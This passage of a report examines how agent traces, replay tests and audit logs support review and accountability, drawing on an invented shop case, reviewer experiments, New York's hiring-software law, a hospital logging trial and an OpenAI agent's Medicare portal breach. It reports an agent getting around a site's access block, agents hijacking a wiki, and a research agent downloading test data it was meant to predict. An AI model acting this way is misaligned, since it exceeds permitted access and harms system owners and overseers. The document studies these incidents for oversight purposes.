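3. Let the agent continue, with a stand-in for the mail service so that no test email reaches a customer.
4. Run both the original and the changed version many times, and compare how often the harm occurs.

Suppose the shop suspects the shipping reply, which listed two parcels without showing which was the customer's. It reruns the task 20 times from just before the first draft with the original reply, and 18 of the letters include the stranger's address. It then adds the order number to each parcel in the reply and does another 20 runs, and only 3 of those letters include the address. These numbers are invented.

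The rate of harm falls from 90% to 15%. If the order numbers had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 such tests. The shop can conclude that the missing order numbers made the leak much more likely, but not that they were the only cause. The address still appeared in three letters, and an employee who checked the drafts could have stopped all of them.

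The test needs repeated runs because a model samples randomly and can produce different letters from the same prompt. If the shop had rerun the original version only once, it would have had a one-in-ten chance of getting a harmless letter, and any useless change made at the same time would then have looked like a cure. Smaller effects take more runs to detect. If the order numbers had reduced the number of harmful letters only from 18 to 15 out of 20, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about 40% of tests. With the same rates over 100 runs of each version, that figure would be about 1%.

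The shop should run the unchanged version first, because the original failure may have been rare. If the agent discloses the address in only one of every 20 reruns, the shop would need hundreds of runs to detect an improvement. A reviewer who tests many possible causes also needs to repeat promising results, since a change may look effective by chance.

**Outside services** change between the failure and the replay. The day after the complaint, the shipping service might report that both parcels have arrived, so the replay has to use the stored reply instead of asking the service again. This works only while the agent asks questions it asked in the original run. If it now responds to the order numbers by asking for details of one parcel, the shop has no stored reply. The shop could write a plausible one, but the result would then depend partly on that guess.

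**Retired models** are harder to work around. If the provider has withdrawn the version that wrote the letter, the shop can only replay the run on a successor. The successor might disclose the address in only 2 of 20 unchanged runs, leaving little harm for a changed version to reduce. A shop that runs an open-weight model can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the weights. Outside investigators may also lack access to the model, as in the Hugging Face case.

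Hosted models also make it harder to change only one thing, because editing an old tool result can disrupt the model's later reasoning. The shop can avoid this by restarting the run right after the edited result, before the model has reasoned about it.

There is little evidence so far on how much replay helps with attribution. Chen and colleagues gave their judge a working copy of each system, so it could propose a faulty step and test the guess by rerunning the system from there. Accuracy on the step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or six more correct answers in 220 runs. The true benefit may be larger. The answer key came from experts who read the traces, so any cause that they missed but a rerun revealed would have counted as a mistake.

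Restoring an earlier state also helps with repairs. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientific research that saves a checkpoint after every query, including the code and data. A reviewer discovered that the system had downloaded test data it was supposed to predict. The researchers could tell from the record when this had happened, so they could return to the end of the fifth round, block the source and repeat the later work.

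### Do people find more errors?

Benchmarks with language models as judges don't show whether a person with a better record finds more faults. To test this, Queen and colleagues randomly assigned eight people to two groups of four. Everyone had an hour to review the same research paper and the code behind it. An AI system had written the paper, which was about predicting the effects of protein mutations. The researchers had planted 36 errors in the paper that misrepresented the code or the logs, leaving out any that seemed too easy, or almost impossible, to find in that time.

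One group had only the paper and the code. The other also had the full record of the research and an audit agent, an AI assistant that could search the record and answer questions about it.

| | Paper and code | With record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of reported problems per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Average number of planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

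The paper's claim of a fourteenfold improvement comes from the second row. The difference is large, but the first group's figure comes from a single planted error that one person found. If that group had found two, the ratio would have been seven. Even with the audit agent, the average reviewer found fewer than one in ten of the planted errors. Some of the other problems people reported may have been real, since an AI-written paper may contain errors that nobody planted.

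We also can't tell how much of the improvement came from the trace. Queen and colleagues told the first group not to use any AI tools, while the second group had both a trace and an AI assistant. Two more groups, one with only the assistant and one with only the trace, would have separated these effects. Reviewers with only the assistant might have done nearly as well as those with both, and reviewers with only the trace might have spent the hour scrolling through logs.

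The assistant also made mistakes. In one session it reported a numerical error in the paper, but the reviewer pointed to a figure that contradicted this. The assistant then distinguished between the two quantities involved and withdrew the claim.

A second experiment tests the trace separately from the assistant, but only with automated reviewers. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a report by DiscoveryAgent and altered 25 of them, for example by inflating a result or removing a caveat. GPT-5.6 Sol then labeled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The researchers repeated this with five different selections of altered claims, and did the same for reports by two other AI systems.

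The reviewer's F1 score combines the share of altered claims it catches with the share of its accusations that are right. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 out of 1 with DiscoveryAgent's trace and 0.268 with only the report. The model and task were the same both times, so the difference comes from access to the trace.

Without the trace, the automated reviewer scored below the 0.67 it would have got by calling every claim misrepresented. This is probably because it could answer "uncertain", which is sensible when there is nothing to check a claim against, but which counted as a miss when the claim had been altered. The experiment therefore shows that a trace lets a reviewer settle questions it would otherwise have to leave open.

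How the trace was organised also mattered. One of the other systems, Kosmos, had reported that one type of measurement covered 44.3% of the data, and the researchers changed this to 58.7%. Only three of six automated reviewers noticed the change. They caught it because they found a summary that pointed to another file with the true figure. In a trace from an ordinary coding agent, a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it had been deleted, and all three reviewers missed this. The evidence was in the trace, but it was spread over several experiments.

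In both experiments, the record contained the correct information, and the reviewer had to notice that the report contradicted it. An auditor would face the same task if the shop claimed that its employee had approved the final letter when the log showed approval of an earlier draft. Deciding whether the employee should have given that approval is a different task, and so is finding a false statement that appears in both the report and the log.

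### Ratings from experts

In *Graph of Trace*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what reviewers thought of a visual record. They built a system in which a second agent watches a research agent and draws its work as a graph while it runs. Five experts in AI, neuroscience and biology used the system in seven case studies, most of which reproduced or analysed existing research.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts gave the graph an average of 4.29 for usability. They gave an average of 2.51 to the alternative, which was reading the agent's dialogue, logs and code. That second average is unreliable because one of its seven ratings was 0.8, which is below the bottom of the stated scale. The graph also scored 4.43 for interpretability, but there is no comparison score for the alternative.

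These are opinions about the display. The experts didn't have to find planted errors, and they knew when they were using the new system. The largest graph, which had 23 steps, scored 2 out of 5 for both usability and interpretability, but two graphs of about 20 steps scored 4 or 5 on both.

A clear graph can also contain wrong links, although the experts judged 120 of the 125 to be correct. After a long run, the second agent sometimes attached a new line of work to the end of the previous one, which made independent experiments look as if one had led to the other. A reviewer who trusted such a link would search for the fault in the wrong branch. LEDGER's inferred links could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

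### A better experiment that nobody has run

In *AutoResearch*, Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026) designed a study that would answer the question more directly. Their software records which evidence each claim in a research paper depends on and marks the claim as out of date when that evidence changes. They planned to have 15 to 30 people with research engineering experience each audit four AI research projects. In each project, one piece of evidence would have become invalid after the AI drafted the paper.

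Every participant would audit two projects with only the agent's usual output and two with the recorded links as well. The order would vary between participants, who would have 15 minutes for each project. The study would measure how long they took to find the faulty evidence, how accurately they identified the claims it affected, and how many outdated statements they missed. The second condition adds the links without adding an AI assistant, which would avoid the main problem with the DiscoveryAgent experiment.

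In October 2026, the paper still listed this design among "Protocols for Studies Not Executed". Kumar and colleagues state that nobody used the system in their reported experiments, and they do not claim that reviewers work faster or miss fewer errors with it. They expect this kind of record to lower "the cost of tracing but not the cost of judging".

Their automated tests do show how much such a reviewer would depend on a complete record. On artificial projects, the software identified every claim affected by a change when all the links were present. When the researchers removed 5% of the links, 17.2% of the claims that should have become invalid still passed as valid. One missing link can be enough for a false claim to pass, because a claim may depend on several pieces of evidence together.

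Even if the study takes place, its participants will know that every project contains a fault, whereas the shop's employees would be reading thousands of ordinary runs with no known faults.

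## Do these records lead to anyone being held to account?

Suppose a reviewer finds that the agent in the shop's run quoted the wrong parcel, and that an employee approved the letter without checking the address against the customer's record. The finding doesn't help the person who lives at 14 Mill Lane until it reaches someone who can make the shop apologise, pay or change its procedures.

### Four links from a record to a consequence

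If accountability means that someone has to answer for an outcome, it depends on four links:

- Record: the shop has a trace that includes the text of the letter and the approval.
- Access: someone outside the shop, such as a regulator or the injured customer's lawyer, can obtain the trace.
- Judgement: someone competent reads it and decides whether the shop broke a rule.
- Consequence: a court, regulator or employer can impose a penalty, order compensation or force a change.

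The process stops if any link fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four links holds in 80% of the cases where the earlier links held. A harmful act then leads to a consequence in about 41% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the shop bought middleware that made its records perfect and changed nothing else, the figure would rise only to about 51%.

Tests of governance layers mostly measure blocked attacks, planted faults and milliseconds of delay. They don't track whether fewer customers are harmed or more are compensated once a layer is in daily use. The evidence on consequences in this section comes from two comparable regimes, a city law on hiring software and a hospital's access logs, and from a break-in by an AI agent in Australia.

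### Records that stop, and records that nobody makes

A company can lose audit log entries without noticing. In a status report, OpenAI (2026) says that when it split one large service into smaller ones in November 2025, it failed to set a variable that one of them needed to publish audit logs. Events from the affected parts of its developer platform never reached the log. A separate fault disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alarm for a fall in the number of log entries. It opened an incident on 19 February 2026, after customers reported the problem.

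Nothing in this account suggests bad faith, but a customer who needed evidence from December might have found a gap in the logs. A simple comparison of request and log entry counts would probably have revealed the fault much sooner.

Public bodies may not even know which systems they should have records for. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city replied that its latest annual report documented more tools than any before it. A rising count may reflect better reporting, but it doesn't show how many tools the agencies left out.

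### Publication without follow-up

New York City also regulates private employers that use software to screen candidates. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results and tell candidates that they use the software.

The main number in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 has complied with the law.

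*Null Compliance* (2024) tested the law about five months after it took effect. In the study, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to candidates (3%).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives that score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would have to publish an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. An employer without a report might have no such tool, might have decided that its tool isn't covered, or might have done the audit and kept it private. The study's title refers to this situation, in which the public cannot tell whether an employer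 has complied.

Requiring employers to publish audits can also discourage them from auditing. The law's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation costs at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit could help the plaintiffs. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, or employers with worse results may not have published them, and the published reports don't show which.

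Auditors also had limited access. Most employers rent their hiring software, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's system and training data. The shop has the same problem with its rented model. The city's rules don't solve the access problem. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they leave the auditor or a standards body to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

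The law's designers expected job seekers to use the public reports when deciding where to apply. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes a study by its staff with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use them. Job seekers also cannot sue under the law. They can complain to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, but *Null Compliance* reports no known complaints as of its publication.

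The New York State Comptroller later examined how the department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of that audit, reports that when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. It also reports that the department found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

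The second result isolates the judgement link unusually well. Both groups of reviewers had the same documents, so better records or wider access would not have closed the gap between their findings. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt describe similar failings and, like DLA Piper, tell employers to expect stricter enforcement. Their firm performs bias audits and DLA Piper advises employers, so both firms have a commercial interest in that prediction.

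The law may have had effects that don't show up in a count of reports. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. It is unclear whether candidates benefited, because no law requires employers to disclose the biases of the human recruiters who would do the screening instead.

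### Logging with follow-up

Hospitals keep logs of who opens which patient's record, and some staff open records out of curiosity or concern for someone they know. A trial at a large US academic medical centre tested what happens when the hospital tells these staff it has noticed.

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports on a trial involving 444 members of a hospital's professional medical staff. Between January and July 2018, the hospital's monitoring system flagged each of them for opening, without permission, the record of a patient they were not treating. The hospital chose 219 of them at random and emailed each one the same night, saying that it had identified them as having opened a record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 received no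 email. The hospital postponed all discipline until the trial was over.

| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further violations | 4 | 326 |

The warning reduced the share of repeat offenders by about 95%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The design is useful because the logs covered both groups equally and the hospital varied only the follow-up. If nobody had read the logs, or if the people who read them had told nobody, the hospital would have had the results in the right-hand column.

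The trial's title calls it nonrandomised, although the text describes a random selection. The description of the statistics includes a sentence about Medicaid costs that seems to belong to another study, although the counts in the table agree with the averages reported elsewhere. One of the three authors worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The trial covered one hospital for seven months, and almost all the repeat violations (313 of 326 among unwarned staff) involved the same patient as the first. The employees were probably following a particular person's case, which may be easier to stop than general browsing.

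| | New York's hiring law | The hospital's access logs |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the record | An auditor, if the employer decides that the law applies | Software, automatically |
| Who reads it | Job seekers, and city staff who rely on complaints | The hospital |
| What follows | Possible fines | A warning the same night, and discipline after the trial |
| Measured result | 18 of 391 employers had published an audit | 2% of warned staff repeated the violation, against 40% of the others |

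The two results measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much follow-up matters. New York has no measurement of whether hiring became fairer, and the hospital didn't compare logging with no logging. But follow-up accounted for most of the difference in the hospital, where the comparison is clean, and New York had hardly any follow-up.

The hospital was also policing its own staff, and it had good reason to prevent breaches that could damage it. No outsider needed access to the logs. The trial therefore gives little evidence of what an organisation does when the records implicate it. It gives even less evidence about agents, since a warning email works on people who fear for their jobs. For the shop, the closest equivalent would be to tell an employee the same day that they had approved a letter with someone else's address in it.

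### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The site provides aggregate statistics, mostly to researchers. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. When the site blocked the agent from some of the data, the agent found a way around the block. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review found no evidence of access to patient records.

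Most of the timeline below comes from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which a minister released on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes them.

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m. (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after a review of past agent runs |
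| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach |
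| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for a regulator and mandatory reporting |

OpenAI had a record of what the agent had done, since its staff could work it out months later. But nobody there seems to have acted on that record for almost eight weeks. Services Australia might never have found out by itself. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

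The access link failed next, by OpenAI's choice. The company knew about the breach for about four weeks before the Australian government did. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he adds that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with other technical people. That may explain why the company sent the news to a general inbox, where it sat for almost 36 hours, rather than to a minister.

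OpenAI wasn't under a clear duty to do more. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to report such breaches, as Jose reported in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a law requiring them to report.

An earlier incident suggests how much can depend on that discretion. A swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it (Fortune, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the employees' claim was about executives.

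Services Australia could judge part of the Medicare case without OpenAI, because the vulnerability was in its own system. To learn what the agent had tried and why, it needed OpenAI's records, which the company controlled, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) that Australia had "no federal oversight of AI models". She wants companies to report the path an agent takes as well as whether it completes the task, which would require the kind of trace that middleware produces.

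Reading such traces at scale is expensive. According to Information Age, OpenAI said its review of possible incidents covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 dedicated processors and cost more than $500,000 a day. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Few regulators could repeat even a small part of that work, so an outside judge would probably have to rely on samples or on the company's own search.

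So far the consequences for OpenAI have been a hearing, an apology and bad publicity. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police had not received a formal report of a crime or opened an investigation. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he didn't answer directly.

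The government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but has not published the full report. It plans a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that hide incidents or refuse independent checks of their models. The review also suggested a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. Parliament will not receive the legislation until 2027. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, asked who would be competent to do the testing and investigating. Its members would get that work, but the enforcement record in New York makes the question a fair one.

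The breach had minor direct effects. A better log inside OpenAI would not by itself have led to Australia being notified sooner, but reading the log faster might have. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised contact with the internet, and that this had let it warn New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. The Medicare notice took nearly twelve weeks. The evidence for this improvement is one case and the company's own account, and the improvement came from an alarm together with a decision to notify people at once.

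### What European law requires in a log

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that screens job applicants, but probably not an agent that answers letters about parcels.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article lists what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

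Article 19 requires the provider of the system to keep these logs, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation that uses it. Both set a minimum of six months, unless other laws require otherwise, and each applies only to logs under that party's control. An employer that rented a hiring agent would not have to keep any part of the trace held on a vendor's servers.

None of these three articles requires an explanation of the model's reasons. The closest provision is Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer could probably comply by saying that the tool scored the candidate 52, the threshold was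 60 and a recruiter confirmed the rejection. The employer might not have to explain why the model produced that score.

The act also lets authorities demand the logs, and fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or, for large companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. But nobody has tested this system yet, because an amending law in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

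The six-month minimum may be too short. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that, in October 2026, OpenAI was reviewing agent tests from as far back as November 2025. A company that deleted its logs after six months would have had none from about the first five months of that period.

### Seeing a system and holding it to account

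Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), the classic version of the sceptical argument, argues that seeing inside a system is different from holding it to account, and that the ideal of transparency often rests on confusing the two. Disclosure does little if the people who receive it have no power to act. It can also bury what matters in detail, and it can leave individuals to protect themselves from far stronger institutions. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the people and organisations that make a system work, not only its code.

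Local Law 144 fits this argument closely, because a job seeker who finds an impact ratio of 0.75 can do little under that law except decline to apply. The hospital supports the argument with the opposite result. Patients didn't see the access logs, but violations fell sharply because the people who could see the logs also had authority over the staff.

One answer is to design records for the people who will have to judge them. Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh called this "reviewability" in a 2021 paper on automated decisions. Norval, Cobbe and Singh apply it to networks of connected devices in *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021). They agree that transparency cannot solve problems by itself. They want a targeted form of it, in which technical logs and organisational records together let someone assess whether the whole process was lawful and worked properly.

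They say the information should be accurate, proportionate, relevant to the kind of accountability involved, and comprehensible to the people who are owed an account. A technical auditor and an ordinary user may therefore need different versions.

For the shop, this would mean keeping the trace of tool calls in the file and adding the shop's decision to let an agent write to customers, the contract with the shipping company, the instructions for employees who approve drafts, and the name of the manager who wrote the outgoing-mail rule. Middleware captures almost none of these additions, because it sits between the agent and its tools, and people make these decisions in meetings and emails.

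Reviewability only partly answers Ananny and Crawford's objection. It can make judgement easier, and it gives outsiders something useful to ask for, but not the right to ask for it or the power to punish. Someone also has to decide what is relevant and proportionate. If the organisation under review decides this alone, it has much the same discretion that let New York employers decide whether the law applied to them.

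### Whom else the record exposes

Records that help hold a company to account also contain information about its customers and workers. The shop's log now holds another copy of the address that the shop should not have disclosed, and anyone with access to the log can read it. Norval and colleagues point out that the EU's data protection law covers any data that can identify a person, directly or in combination with other data. So the law would probably still cover the log if the shop masked the name but kept the order number.

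Under the same law, an organisation should know where its personal data came from, which is a reason to keep provenance records. A shop could reconcile keeping records with deleting data by storing the full text of letters separately from their hashes, as Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest, and deleting the text on a fixed date.

For employees, an audit trail is a form of surveillance. An entry that shows whether someone approved a letter before it went out also shows when that person was working, and a day's entries show roughly how fast. A manager could turn these entries into a productivity score without collecting any more data. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but it doesn't give them a veto.

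False alarms are more serious when someone follows up on them. In the hospital trial, later checks confirmed that every flagged access was a real violation, so nobody was warned unfairly. Few monitoring systems will be that accurate. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless calls in its own test. If each of those flags had triggered a warning to the employee supervising the agent, more innocent employees than careless ones would soon have been warned.

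People can also blame the wrong person when the record is accurate. The only person named in the trace of the shop's run is the employee who clicked "approve". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and in her comparison the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over.

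New York's law has a similar effect on organisations. It places its duties on employers because the city has no authority over vendors based elsewhere, even though vendors usually build and maintain the software. An employer can therefore be held responsible for a model that neither it nor its auditor can examine.

The shop could reduce this risk by also recording in each approval entry what was on the employee's screen, how long the draft was open, how many drafts were waiting, and who had set the pace of work. If the shop expected 600 approvals in an eight-hour shift, the employee had 48 seconds for each, and the manager who set that pace should have to explain it. If the employee had ten minutes, clear instructions and an on-screen warning that the address didn't match the customer's record, the same fields would support holding the employee responsible.
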